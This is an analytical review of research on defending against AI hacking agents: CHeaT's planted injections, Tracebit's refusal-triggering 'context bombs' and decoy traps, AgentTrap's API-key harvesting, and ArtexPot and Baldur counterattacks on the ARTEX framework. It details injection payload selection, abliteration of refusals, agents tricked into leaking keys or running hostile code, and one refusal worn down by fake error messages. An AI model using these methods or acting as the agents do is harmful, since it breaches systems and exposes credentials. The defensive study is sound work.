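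PentestGPT never identified the real way into any of the defended machines. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report this as a 100% success rate in protecting eleven machines, but the agent had failed to break into four of them even without the defence. The test is therefore evidence of protection on only the other seven, where successful break-ins fell from 14 in 21 runs to none. That drop is too large to put down to chance, but it doesn't show that the defence always works. If the agent's true success rate against those seven defended machines were as high as 13%, it would still fail all 21 runs about one time in 20.

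The figures for root access are harder to interpret. PentestGPT never got into CornHub, yet it gained root access there in all three runs. The testers presumably gave it a login to score the later stages separately, in which case these figures don't count complete attacks.

A person had to run every command, so the result may also depend on how literally the testers followed the agent's suggestions. The paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide from the testers which version of a machine they were attacking.

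### How 55–67% became 100%

The dataset score is the chance that one planted text works on a model that has just read it. The machine score is the share of attacks that failed when the agent might come across ten such texts. If each text works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* texts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 10, this is 99.97%, so a 55% rate for single payloads is consistent with a near-perfect result on the machines. The researchers make a similar calculation for Llama, the most resistant model in their worst-case comparison, and put the figure above 95% after five trap techniques.

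The formula assumes, however, that the agent reads all ten texts and that one success stops the attack. The second assumption may not hold, because misinformation counts as a success as soon as it reaches the agent's notes, and an agent can write down ten false leads and still try the real one.

A separate experiment helps to explain why PentestGPT didn't. PentestGPT keeps its notes as a list of possible tasks. The researchers started with one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, and then added irrelevant ones. When the list reached about 60 tasks, PentestGPT picked the right one only about 20% of the time, even though it was still on the list. In the machine test, too, the researchers saw fake leads lengthen the notes and displace useful work. The 100% figure therefore depends heavily on how badly this agent handled a long list.

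To select the strongest payloads for the machine test, the researchers ranked the techniques and the places to plant them by their scores on the dataset. They took the best ten of each and drew ten of the resulting 100 combinations at random for each machine. The appendix instead describes each machine's ten as the top ten combinations, which would be a stricter selection. With GPT-4o, the 100 combinations succeeded 86.4% of the time on average, compared with 55.3% for the full dataset. If the agent read all ten planted texts, about nine would work on average, compared with five or six if they were drawn from the full dataset.

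Most of that gain seems to come from the choice of places. Keeping the best ten techniques removed only one of the dataset's eleven, while keeping the best ten places removed seven of seventeen. This seems to conflict with the researchers' remark that the place made little difference. The best places were the output of a planted program and file names that appear in network scans and directory listings.

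The 100% figure is a best case because of how the researchers selected the payloads. They wrote and refined them on GPT-4o, ranked them using scores that included PentestGPT and GPT-4o, and then ran the machine test on PentestGPT with GPT-4o. A fairer test would choose the payloads on one set of models and try them on another. The study also did not test randomly chosen payloads, which would show how much the selection contributed, or the same amount of harmless text, which would show whether the payloads work because of their content or just because they add clutter.

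### Tests on models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the eleven-machine test. USENIX Security requires the materials for all accepted papers to be permanently available, according to its *Badges* page, but this doesn't mean anyone has reproduced the results. Two papers from November 2026, *Optional Traps* and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, discuss CHeaT but test their own decoys.

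The closest independent test, in *AgentSnare*, gave a very different result. It adapted 13 of CHeaT's 15 techniques, leaving out the loop and the disruptive tokens, and planted them all in 15 vulnerable web applications. A newer version of PentestGPT then attacked the applications using four models from 2026. A target counted as exploited if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Exploited, no defence | Exploited, with planted texts |
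|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13/15 | 13/15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11/15 | 11/15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3/15 | 3/15 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2/15 | 2/15 |

Eight of the 13 texts had no visible effect, and the other five each led the agent to take one or two extra actions. For example, one text claimed that a certain user had a weak password, which was meant to make the agent spend hours guessing it. The agent looked at the list of accounts, saw that no such user existed and moved on. It also recovered a version number that hidden characters were meant to obscure.

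Several things weaken this as a refutation. The team was promoting a rival system, and it planted the texts mainly in web page comments, which were not among the best places in CHeaT's own ranking. The scoring could also hide a moderate effect. If the texts had cut the success rate of a single attempt from 100% to 50%, a set of three attempts would still include at least one success seven times out of eight. But the records of what the agents did are consistent with the scores, and the models were far more recent than GPT-4o.

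The choice of agent may also matter. PentestGPT captured the flag in two of six runs against the fixed-reply decoy that Wang and colleagues tested, down from five without it. None of the other seven agents did worse with the decoy than without it. Six runs are too few to show whether PentestGPT is unusually easy to distract, but a new test of CHeaT should include other agents.

Only part of the study can now be repeated exactly. Anyone can still download Llama 3.1 and score the dataset on it, but GPT-4o, which the machine test used, has been retired. A team with a newer model would have to rerun the attacks without defences, and would probably break into more of the eleven machines. The written solutions have also been public since June 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. An agent that has memorised the way into a machine is probably less likely to be misled by a planted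 note claiming there isn't one.

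## Tracebit's context bombs: refusal triggers and time-wasting traps in a cloud account

Most of CHeaT's planted texts work only if the model treats a false claim as true, and the newer models in the *AgentSnare* test mostly didn't. But a text can stop an agent that doesn't believe or obey it if it contains material that the model or its provider refuses to process. The security company Tracebit tested such refusal triggers in July 2026 and called them context bombs. In October it tested nine other traps, which waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets, and called those context bombs too.

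Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoys such as fake credentials that raise an alert when someone reads or uses them. It added context bombs to its product the same week it published the July study, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company wanted to slow attackers down because its canaries left defenders little time to respond. In June it had tested ten models in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Cox (2026) writes in *Context bombs*, the company's announcement of the July study, that the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that canaries gave the defender a head start of about eight minutes. In that time a security team would have to notice the alert, understand it and contain the attack.

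### How a string in a fake secret stops an agent

For Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), the researchers hid each string in a fake entry in Secrets Manager, the AWS service where companies keep passwords and keys. They illustrate the effect with an agent running on a DeepSeek model:

1. The agent lists the account's secrets and finds 21.
2. It reads the fake one, which sends the defender an alert.
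3. The harness adds the secret's value to the model's context, which by then holds about 41,000 tokens.
4. DeepSeek's service returns an error about risky content in place of the model's next step.
5. The run halts.

Either of two safeguards can cause such a halt. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (September 2026) explains that training can teach a model to refuse certain material. The provider hosting the model can also run separate software that checks inputs and outputs and blocks the conversation. The error in the DeepSeek example appears to come from a provider's check.

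The effect lasts because the string stays in the context, which the harness resends to the model at every step. The journalist Dan Goodin quotes Tracebit's chief executive, Andy Smith, as saying, "Once they get that into their context they are going to keep refusing."

Malware authors used this idea before Tracebit did. Tracebit cites a 2025 report by the security company Check Point on malware that contained a message telling AI analysis tools the file was harmless. Another company, Socket, found malicious software packages with strings written to make such tools refuse to analyse them.

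### Finding strings that still work late in an attack

A string that triggers a refusal in a nearly empty prompt mostly fails in a real attack. By the time an agent finds the fake secret, its context usually holds tens of thousands of tokens of commands and results, so the sensitive text is a tiny part of what the model or the provider's filter assesses. Tracebit wanted strings short enough to fit where agents look, including environment variables and database columns, so it didn't plant pages of such text.

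The researchers also wanted subject matter that safety systems would treat as unsafe but that a company could tolerate having in its own account. They mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has reached the fake secret has already shown that it will carry out an attack.

To screen candidate strings cheaply, the researchers built a fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs to find ones that cause a failure. It ran an agent in a small simulated AWS account and gave the agent routine maintenance tasks that would lead it to the strings. The researchers discarded most candidates and tried the rest in the full test account.

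Which topics worked depended on the model. Strings about dangerous biology stopped the two Western models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Strings in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects often stopped the three Chinese models, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, when Chinese providers hosted them. Adding standard injection wording, such as an urgent note to any AI assistant, often helped. CHeaT found that similar wording made most of its payloads less effective because the model noticed the manipulation. Being noticed may matter less here, since a model that notices the string can still refuse to continue.

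Because of the screening, a defender should probably expect worse results than Tracebit reported. Tracebit published the strings that still worked in the full test account, and it matched topics to models. A defender who doesn't know which model will attack would have to plant several strings and hope the agent reads the right one.

### The AWS range

The range was a purpose-built AWS account with about 300 resources, such as storage, databases and servers, named and configured to look like a company's live system. Tracebit added misconfigurations that opened ten attack paths. One of the simpler paths was to collect passwords left in settings. In a harder one, the agent rewrote an access policy to make itself an administrator.

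Each agent started with access keys for a low-privilege account. Its instructions were to act as a red teamer, explore the environment fully, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and stay stealthy where possible. Opus ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness because Anthropic had made that a condition of permitting the tests. The other four models ran in OpenCode, so differences between Opus and the rest may partly reflect the harness.

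The researchers scored each run from its transcript and tool use, counting the completed attack paths and placing the run in one of five tiers. The tiers ranged from little more than successful reconnaissance to full administrator access with a lasting way back into the account.

Tracebit said in November that the range can now run 120 separate copies of the environment at once, and that every experiment starts in a blank copy. The most complex scenario imitates a pharmaceutical company. Without deception in place, an agent takes roughly 15 to 20 minutes to compromise it fully.

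The researchers had several problems that another team could easily repeat. Some agents realised that the AWS account was fake, and an agent that suspects a test may not attack as it otherwise would. Others found footholds left by earlier agents, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the defence. The scoring code also missed some completed attacks. A flag hidden on each target would have caught the attacks that ended in stolen data. But an agent that makes itself an administrator may have no flag to bring back, so the scoring has to check what changed in the account.

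### The July results

The study had 152 scored runs, about 15 for each model in each condition. The account contained no decoys in the baseline and one fake secret with a context bomb in the other condition. Tracebit told the agents nothing about decoys in either condition.

| Average of five models | Baseline | Context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
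| Any attack path completed | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Tracebit highlights a different measure for each model, so the next table shows how far each measure fell but can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | Measure | Baseline | Context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
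| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, Gemini also gained administrator access with a lasting foothold, the worst outcome, in 60% of baseline runs but in none of the runs with the bomb in place.

These drops are far too large to be chance. Like CHeaT's perfect score, though, the zero for Opus comes from few runs (about 15), so the true rate could be as high as about 18%.

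Kimi was the weakest of the five at gaining administrator access and also the least affected by the bombs. Tracebit concludes that the strongest agents "fall the hardest". This is partly because a low success rate cannot fall far. The agents that got furthest also nearly always explored enough to read the fake secret, whereas an agent could complete one or two minor steps before reaching it, which may explain the rest of the difference.

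The agents' instructions probably helped the defence here. Tracebit told them to explore the whole account, which makes it natural to read every secret. An attacker who wants one database could tell the agent to look for nothing else, and that agent might never read the string. The study didn't test such a narrow goal.

Even when the bomb failed to stop an agent, the canary still raised an alert. No agent in the bombed account completed an attack path without triggering one.

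### A decoy with a string against no decoy at all

The July baseline had no decoys, so the fall from 57% to 5% is the combined effect of the fake secret and the string inside it. The Mantis test had the same limitation.

Two other results suggest that the string was mainly responsible for stopping the agents. In the DeepSeek example, the halt comes directly after the agent reads the string, and an ordinary password wouldn't cause a provider to return an error about risky content. Tracebit's October study, described below, had a baseline with ordinary canaries and no context bombs. In that baseline, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, so canaries alone did almost nothing to stop them. That study used a partly different set of models and different objectives, so it only partly fills the gap.

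Tracebit left out runs that failed for unrelated reasons, such as a context overflow or an unavailable model. These exclusions are harder to assess because the defence itself can work by making the provider return an error. The true effect is larger than reported if the researchers mistook some blocks for outages and dropped them, or smaller if they counted some outages as blocks. They don't say how many July runs they dropped. For the June benchmark, Tracebit mentions both 951 attack runs and 599 scored runs, so the number of exclusions on this range may be large.

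The July study also left out OpenAI's models, which Tracebit had no reliable way to test at the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards prevented it from attacking the range at all.

### Models without guardrails

Schneier's objection that refusal triggers work only on models with guardrails applies most clearly to open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker who runs such a model privately avoids the provider's checks and can also weaken the refusals it learned in training by editing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This is called abliteration. Tracebit cites a report by the security company Sophos that members of the ransomware group The Gentlemen had promoted an uncensored Qwen model in their internal chats.

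In September, Tracebit tried its July strings on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and on an abliterated version of it, and neither stopped. The test shows that a model can learn to refuse some requests and still not react to these strings. It doesn't show that abliteration defeats context bombs, because the unmodified model also carried on.

Tracebit then switched to an ordinary indirect prompt injection, a forged instruction telling the agent to halt. The injection stopped both versions in initial tests. It doesn't depend on a refusal, but it works only on models that still obey injected instructions. A result on a model with 27 billion parameters is weak evidence of how the strongest models would respond.

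Removing the refusals didn't seem to make Qwen a better attacker. On the AWS range, the original gained administrator access in 8 of 39 runs (20.5%) and the abliterated builds in 1 of 43 (2.3%). The abliterated builds also took more than twice as long to reach their first critical action. However, the setups differed in other ways. For example, the abliterated release came with its own standing instructions never to refuse. Tracebit accepts that it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone.

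### Nine traps that don't rely on refusals

By October Tracebit had moved on from refusals. Its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested seven models: OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber, Anthropic's Opus, and the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each agent had two hours to reach up to nine objectives, which covered accessing protected data, running code and gaining privileges.

The baseline account contained standard canaries. The researchers added each of the nine traps separately, then all nine together. Including the baseline, this made eleven conditions per model, with about ten runs in each and 773 runs in total. The comparison is much fairer than July's because it shows what the traps add to decoys that a company might already have. It still doesn't separate the effect of a trap's wording from the effect of the extra files and services that come with it.

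The traps work in quite different ways:

- A fake penetration-test report describes real targets as canaries, so that the agent avoids them.
- Staged encryption gives the agent protected files to crack. The cracking is real work and takes real time.
- A slow recovery service makes the agent wait and try again.
- An endless service keeps returning more material. In one run it led GLM through 825 pages containing the same six fragments. GLM recognised that the service was effectively endless, as Tracebit reports.
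- A trap called Grandstanding tries to persuade the agent to disclose what access it has and what it intends to do.

None of the traps needs its own language model. The defender sets them up once, and the attacker pays for every step the agent spends on them.

The fake report had the most striking effect of any single trap. Together, Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs, but in only 2 of 40 with the report in place. Some agents accepted its warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

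An earlier finding may help explain this. In the June benchmark, telling agents that they might face deception cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. Cox wrote in July that defenders couldn't use this because they don't write the attacker's prompt. With the fake report, they can put a similar warning in the account for the agent to find.

The next table shows how many runs reached at least one objective with all nine traps in place.

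| Model | Canaries only | Canaries and nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | All | 8/10 |
| Opus | All | 3/10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 10/10 | 2/10 |
| Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39/40 | 0/40 |
| All seven | 70/71 | 13/70 |

For the four models in the fourth row, the report alone cut successes to 2 in 40, so the other eight traps can't have added much on this measure. For Astra, most attacks still succeeded at least partly with all nine traps in place.

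The average number of objectives per run fell 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, describes this as a cut in attack success of up to 91%, but the attack success rate fell about 81%, from 99% to 19%.

The protection was also uneven. An average of 0.23 objectives per run over 70 runs comes to about 16 objectives, and Astra, with 1.1 per run, accounts for about 11 of them. A defender facing Astra therefore gets much less protection than the average suggests. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in future models' training data.

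The two studies also excluded different kinds of runs. In October, Tracebit left out refusals and provider blocks along with technical failures, so setting off a safeguard did not count as a success for the traps. This is cautious, but it could still distort the comparison if the traps caused more refusals than the baseline did, because the remaining runs would then come from a different mix of attacks.

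### What an objective costs the attacker

Tracebit also measured the attacker's bill per objective:

cost per objective = model spending in all runs of a condition ÷ objectives reached in those runs

The cost per objective includes spending on failed runs, since the attacker has to pay for those too. For example, when Tracebit added all nine traps, Astra's average bill per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, while the average number of objectives it achieved fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Its cost per objective therefore rose more than eightfold, from about $2.31 to $19.79, although its bill rose less than fourfold.

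For six of the models together, the cost per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10, a factor of 23. Tracebit left out Cyber because its cost records were incomplete. Across the models, spending rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9, so most of the 23-fold increase comes from agents reaching fewer objectives rather than from the traps making each attack more expensive. Three of the six models reached no objectives, but their spending still counts towards the total.

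$31.10 is still very little to pay for access to a company's protected data. Tracebit concedes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel. It considers keeping agents away from their targets more valuable than making attacks more expensive.

### Delay, and traps that help the attacker

Delaying an attack can be useful even when it eventually succeeds. GLM reached at least one objective in all ten baseline runs and all ten runs with staged encryption, but its average time to the first objective rose from 4.0 minutes to 31.2 minutes with staged encryption. That would have given a defender who responded to the first alert about 27 more minutes to shut the agent out.

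With all nine traps in place, no agent reached an objective in the first five minutes, whereas agents did so in 41 of 71 baseline runs. Tracebit calls this result exploratory.

Total running time is a weaker measure. Astra worked for 81 minutes on average with the traps and 9 minutes without them, but this includes work it did after reaching an objective. If an agent spends an hour on a fake service after copying the protected data, the trap has cost the agent's operator some money but hasn't protected the defender. The two-hour limit also cuts off the longest runs, so the study can't show how long a trap would hold an agent with no time limit.

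Time to the first objective has a different flaw, because it includes only the runs that reached one. Cyber failed in six of ten runs with a trap called HTTP parser pressure, so its average time covers only the other four. If a trap stops only the slower attacks, the average can fall, making an effective trap appear to speed up the attacker.

The fake penetration-test report worked best of the traps against four weaker attackers, but it seems to have helped the strongest one, Astra. Tracebit acknowledges that Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. A likely reason is that the report names real targets. An agent that believes the report avoids those targets, but one that doubts it can use it as a list of places to look. A defender could reduce this risk by describing only decoys in the report, but then it would no longer steer a credulous agent away from anything valuable.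 Tracebit didn't test that version.

### The defender's own AI tools

Companies now run AI agents in the accounts they are trying to protect. Tracebit notes that coding agents on engineers' laptops hold real cloud credentials and read everything they can reach, including canaries. If one reads a context bomb, it may refuse to continue for the same reason an attacker's agent would.

Neither study measured how often this happens, but the July screening is evidence that it can. The researchers picked the strings that stopped the fuzzer's agents, which were doing routine maintenance.

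Tracebit suggests two precautions. The first is for a company to plant strings aimed at models it doesn't use itself. A company whose engineers work with Claude, for example, could plant only the strings that stop Chinese models. But attackers use Claude too, as in the campaign Anthropic detected in 2025, so this choice would leave the account open to an attacker running Opus, the model on which the July bombs had the strongest effect.

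The second is to place the strings carefully. An agent fixing a fault will probably read only the secret it needs, while an attacker's agent is more likely to read them all. This should help, although a legitimate agent sometimes needs to read every secret too, for example when it audits the account or looks for expired passwords.

Tracebit's product adds a setting that teaches approved agents to avoid canaries and labels alerts by whether an approved agent caused them. If the setting identifies individual canaries, it needs to be kept secret, because an attacker who finds it on an engineer's laptop could use it to avoid the canaries.

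People may also come across the strings, and most would be alarmed to find unexplained text about dangerous biology in a company account. Tracebit therefore stores the strings in base64, a standard encoding that looks like random letters. In early tests, the models decoded the text and still triggered their safeguards about 90% of the time. The company's own agents can decode the text just as easily, so the encoding does not protect them.

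The October traps could cause problems that are harder to notice. A context bomb that interrupts a legitimate agent causes a visible failure, but a security agent misled by the fake penetration-test report might treat a real database as a decoy and leave it out of a check without any error message.

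## AgentTrap and ArtexPot: making an agent give up a key or run code

Tracebit's traps stop or delay an agent but don't target its operator's machine. Two tests from late 2026 did, as Mantis had two years earlier. In the first, Wang and colleagues used a decoy called AgentTrap to obtain the API key that gives the agent access to its model. In the second, the San Francisco security company NebuSec built ArtexPot, a set of decoys that run the defender's code on the attacker's side. Both tests made giving up the key or running the code look to the agent like the next step of the attack, and neither relied on ordering the model to abandon its task.

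### How AgentTrap builds up to its request

AgentTrap adds an extra *endpoint* (an address that accepts requests) to a web application. The application's normal pages don't lead to this "sentinel" endpoint, so ordinary users are unlikely to reach it, but an agent searching for hidden addresses can find it.

A language model run by the defender controls the replies, using the agent's latest request, the earlier exchanges and the actual state of the application. Wang and colleagues base the replies on the real application because a model that invented them might contradict itself, and an agent that noticed might go back to the real target. The drawback is that the defender has to run a model, which none of Tracebit's traps require.

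The attempt to get the key comes late in the exchange:

1. The agent finds the endpoint, and the first replies give it only limited information.
2. The agent keeps probing with more specific inputs, and the replies make a flaw look increasingly real.
3. Once the agent's behaviour meets a set condition, the endpoint asks for an API key in return for privileged access.

As in Mantis, the request comes only after the agent has committed to the decoy. The paper describes this condition only in general terms, such as continued probing and increasingly targeted requests, so another team would have to define its own.

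### Which agents gave up a key

The test ran in a closed sandbox with two separate endpoints. The real one had an SQL injection flaw that led to a flag, and the other was the decoy. Wang and colleagues chose eight publicly available agents whose GitHub repositories average more than 28,000 stars. Each agent ran six times per arm, three times on each of its two models.

The agents took the flag in 46 of 48 runs with no defence and 38 with AgentTrap. They took it in 44 runs with the fixed reply and 43 with the three-interaction rule, the two simpler decoys. AgentTrap captured nine keys, the three-interaction rule captured five, and the fixed reply captured none.

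If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 46 and 38 only about 3% of the time. The differences between AgentTrap and the two simpler decoys are small enough to be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish that timing the request by the agent's behaviour works better than counting to three.

The totals also hide how unevenly the defence worked. The next table combines both models for each agent.

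| Agent | Models | Flag taken, no defence | Flag taken, AgentTrap | Keys captured, AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | DeepSeek | 6/6 | 2/6 | 5/6 |
| PentestAgent | DeepSeek | 5/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| PentestGPT | Claude | 5/6 | 4/6 | 0/6 |
| Strix | DeepSeek | 6/6 | 5/6 | 0/6 |
| AIDA and Claude Code | Claude | 12/12 | 12/12 | 0/12 |
| pentest-ai and PentAGI | DeepSeek | 12/12 | 12/12 | 0/12 |
| All eight | | 46/48 | 38/48 | 9/48 |

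CAI and PentestAgent gave up all nine keys and accounted for six of the eight prevented attacks. The other six agents took the flag in 35 of 36 runs without a defence and 33 of 36 with AgentTrap. A difference of two runs means little. PentestGPT, for example, took the flag in five of six runs with no defence and in all six against the three-interaction decoy.

Most of the effect came from the smaller of the two DeepSeek models. When CAI and PentestAgent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, AgentTrap captured a key in all six runs and the agents never reached the flag. On the larger V4 Pro, it captured three keys in six runs, and the agents took the flag in five, so at least two of the three captures came from runs in which the agent also took the flag.

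AgentTrap also didn't consistently increase the attacking agents' running time and token use more than the other decoys did. Wang and colleagues found that the fixed reply was a simple and effective way to increase both.

### Models that refused and a harness that hid the key

The agents that kept their keys did so for different reasons. In AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT, the model recognised that the endpoint was set up to harvest credentials and refused to send the key. Wang and colleagues credit the models' reasoning rather than any protection in the agents.

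Strix was safe because its attack tools run in a sandbox that has no access to the process holding the API key. Even if the model had followed the request, it could not have found the key.

CAI had a weaker protection, a standing instruction to check the target's responses for malicious content. CAI still gave up its key in five of six runs, because the request made the key look like a value the exploit needed.

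The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT ran only on Claude models, and the other five agents ran only on DeepSeek models. With the models swapped, Claude Code might have given up its key and CAI might not have. Wang and colleagues also don't explain why pentest-ai and PentAGI never gave up a key, even though they ran on the same two DeepSeek models as CAI.

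Strix's result of zero captured keys is also ambiguous, because readers can't tell from it whether the model was fooled. A team repeating the test should separately record whether the agent tried to find and send a key and whether a key arrived.

The researchers plan to test with more runs, more kinds of weakness and a real deployment, where they would also measure interference with legitimate users. The claim that the sentinel endpoint does not interfere with these users is so far based only on its design. A company's own security scanner might well find the endpoint, because it also searches for hidden addresses.

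### ARTEX, an attack framework in real use

The AgentTrap test used agents chosen for their popularity. ArtexPot targets ARTEX, an open-source framework that criminals and state-sponsored groups are known to use. In ARTEX, a planner divides an attack among several worker agents, which run scanners and other commands. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

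According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised testing and removed it from GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. A later count in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) was 8,427, including 7,596 that first appeared after the removal. These counts don't measure the number of attackers, because testers and researchers also run ARTEX and one operator may have several consoles.

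Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. In one campaign described by the FBI, they copied the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the framework, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon.

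The damage from another campaign, against customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, is less clear. The bulletin dated November 13 describes access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, but the version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins to them.

Models from the DeepSeek Flash family are the most common on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that investigators have analysed. The FBI attributes this to their low cost, capability and lack of noticeable guardrails when the operator describes the attack as a penetration test. A model from that family gave up its key in all six AgentTrap runs with CAI and PentestAgent. Real attackers therefore seem to commonly use the combination that did worst in the lab, a cheap model in a harness that doesn't hide the key.

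### ArtexPot's seven decoys

NebuSec studied version 0.3.15 of ARTEX to find where data from a target enters the agent's working environment. David (2026) explains in *ARTEX Honeypots* that in this version the control program, all the worker agents and every command they run share one container. A container is an isolated environment that uses the host computer's operating-system kernel. Everything in this one runs as root, with full control of the container and unrestricted outgoing network access. Any code that runs there can reach the operator's model API key, the database credentials and the key that signs console logins, because the container holds them too.

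The seven decoys are fake web services that offer an attacker something valuable. They run the defender's code in different ways:

- One decoy exposes the folder in which version-control software keeps a project's history. The agent uses a standard tool to rebuild the project from it. The tool is supposed to strip out dangerous settings, but NebuSec found a way past that check, so rebuilding the project runs the hidden code.
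- Three decoys supply data that runs code when a program loads it. Two use a Python format for saved data whose official documentation warns against loading files from untrusted sources. The third supplies a compiled program that does something different from the harmless-looking source code beside it.
- Three decoys offer working credentials that the agent can get only by running a helper program or software package from the supposed vendor.

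None of these requires prompt injection. In the first four decoys, the code runs as a side effect of routine work, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would find none. A model that recognises the data format as dangerous could still avoid the trap, but it would have to treat the file itself as unsafe.

With the helper programs, the agent does have to decide to run unfamiliar code. NebuSec reports that the agent saw the risk and went ahead because the reward was real. The company designed the last of these decoys using what it learned from testing the first six.

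### What NebuSec measured

NebuSec ran unmodified copies of ARTEX with default settings and started each run in a fresh container. It tested the first six decoys with DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, with three runs per model on each decoy. NebuSec's code ran in 33 of 36 runs (92%), usually in under three minutes and once in 27 seconds. NebuSec tested and reported the seventh decoy separately, and it succeeded in all eight runs.

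NebuSec set a higher standard for success than the single test command used for Mantis. It required four proof tasks, which included running a compiled program and another program 1.5 MB in size. A signal that the agent had made contact didn't count as success.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that NebuSec also planted eight prompt injections containing direct instructions in the decoys. The agent downloaded seven of them and obeyed none. Another 17 attempts to insert a command into the agent's own command line failed.

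This supports Pasquini and colleagues' suspicion in *Say Shibboleth* that a demand built into the service would work better on current models than an instruction addressed to them. But it isn't a controlled comparison, because NebuSec designed the decoys specifically for ARTEX and there is no sign that it put the same effort into the injections. Eight failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%.

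The 92% is a counterattack success rate for traps that NebuSec selected itself, measured on two model setups with different tasks. NebuSec sent the agents straight to the decoys, so the result doesn't show how often an agent on a company network would find one or prefer it to a real weakness. Finding one may not be the main obstacle, since Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that a modified version of ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 test runs. But the experiment had no real target, so it has no attack success rate, and the decoys may not have protected anything.

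Some of the traps may also stop working soon. NebuSec reported the flaw in the project-rebuilding tool to its maintainer on November 28, the day it published its results, so an update could disable the decoy that relies on it. Versions of ARTEX differ, and a developer could add a sandbox to any of them.

NebuSec has released ArtexPot's code for research and demonstration and warns that hacking back without authorisation is illegal in many jurisdictions. NebuSec designed its public honeypot to collect basic information from a visitor's machine and then disconnect.

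### A refusal that didn't last

The Danish company Baldur Security published a similar test on the same day as NebuSec. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) describes planting a fake encrypted login key on the company's website, with a note saying that a script would decrypt it. ARTEX, running on the model GLM-5.3, downloaded and read the script, but refused to run it because it suspected a trap. It had also found Baldur's research page and used it as a reference for the trick.

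Joensen then had the server return fake error messages instead of hostile code. The messages suggested that the agent's cautious way of fetching the script was causing a technical fault. The first few responses were harmless, so inspecting them revealed nothing dangerous. After several failed attempts, the agent ran the script in the way the messages suggested. By then, the server was sending code that gave Joensen control of the container.

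This is a single documented run on one model, so it can't provide a success rate, but it shows that one refusal isn't enough to classify an agent as resistant. A referee who stopped the run after the refusal would have recorded the trap as failed. An exercise with a multi-step trap should continue until the agent reaches its normal budget, and the log should record each refusal and what happened next.

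The setup is a poor model for a lab because the bait was on the company's own website, where other people's AI agents could presumably have read it too. A private copy of the site would have avoided that risk.

In another demonstration, published on November 20, a researcher at the investment firm a16z Crypto got an agent to run an unfamiliar program by scrambling its code to make it hard to analyse. Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes an isolated offline lab where the agent had to pass several verification steps to reach its target, one of which involved the program. Scrambling the code raised the share of runs in which the agent executed the program from under 10% to nearly 100%, over roughly 100 trials. The models included recent versions of DeepSeek Flash and GLM Flash.

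The researcher's explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding completed tasks, encourages it to take shortcuts. That could explain why agents ran the scrambled program, but not why they so rarely ran the readable one. Perhaps they could see that it was dangerous or work out the answer without running it. In Heckel's test, too, Llama tended to read a downloaded script before using it. Scrambling makes that precaution useless, so the agent has to either run the program or give up.

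### The earlier attack on CAI

Security researchers knew about this weakness in attack agents before 2026. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested CAI, which later gave up most keys to AgentTrap. Rynning had found that a hostile web server could take over the agent and had reported the problem to the developers. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI.

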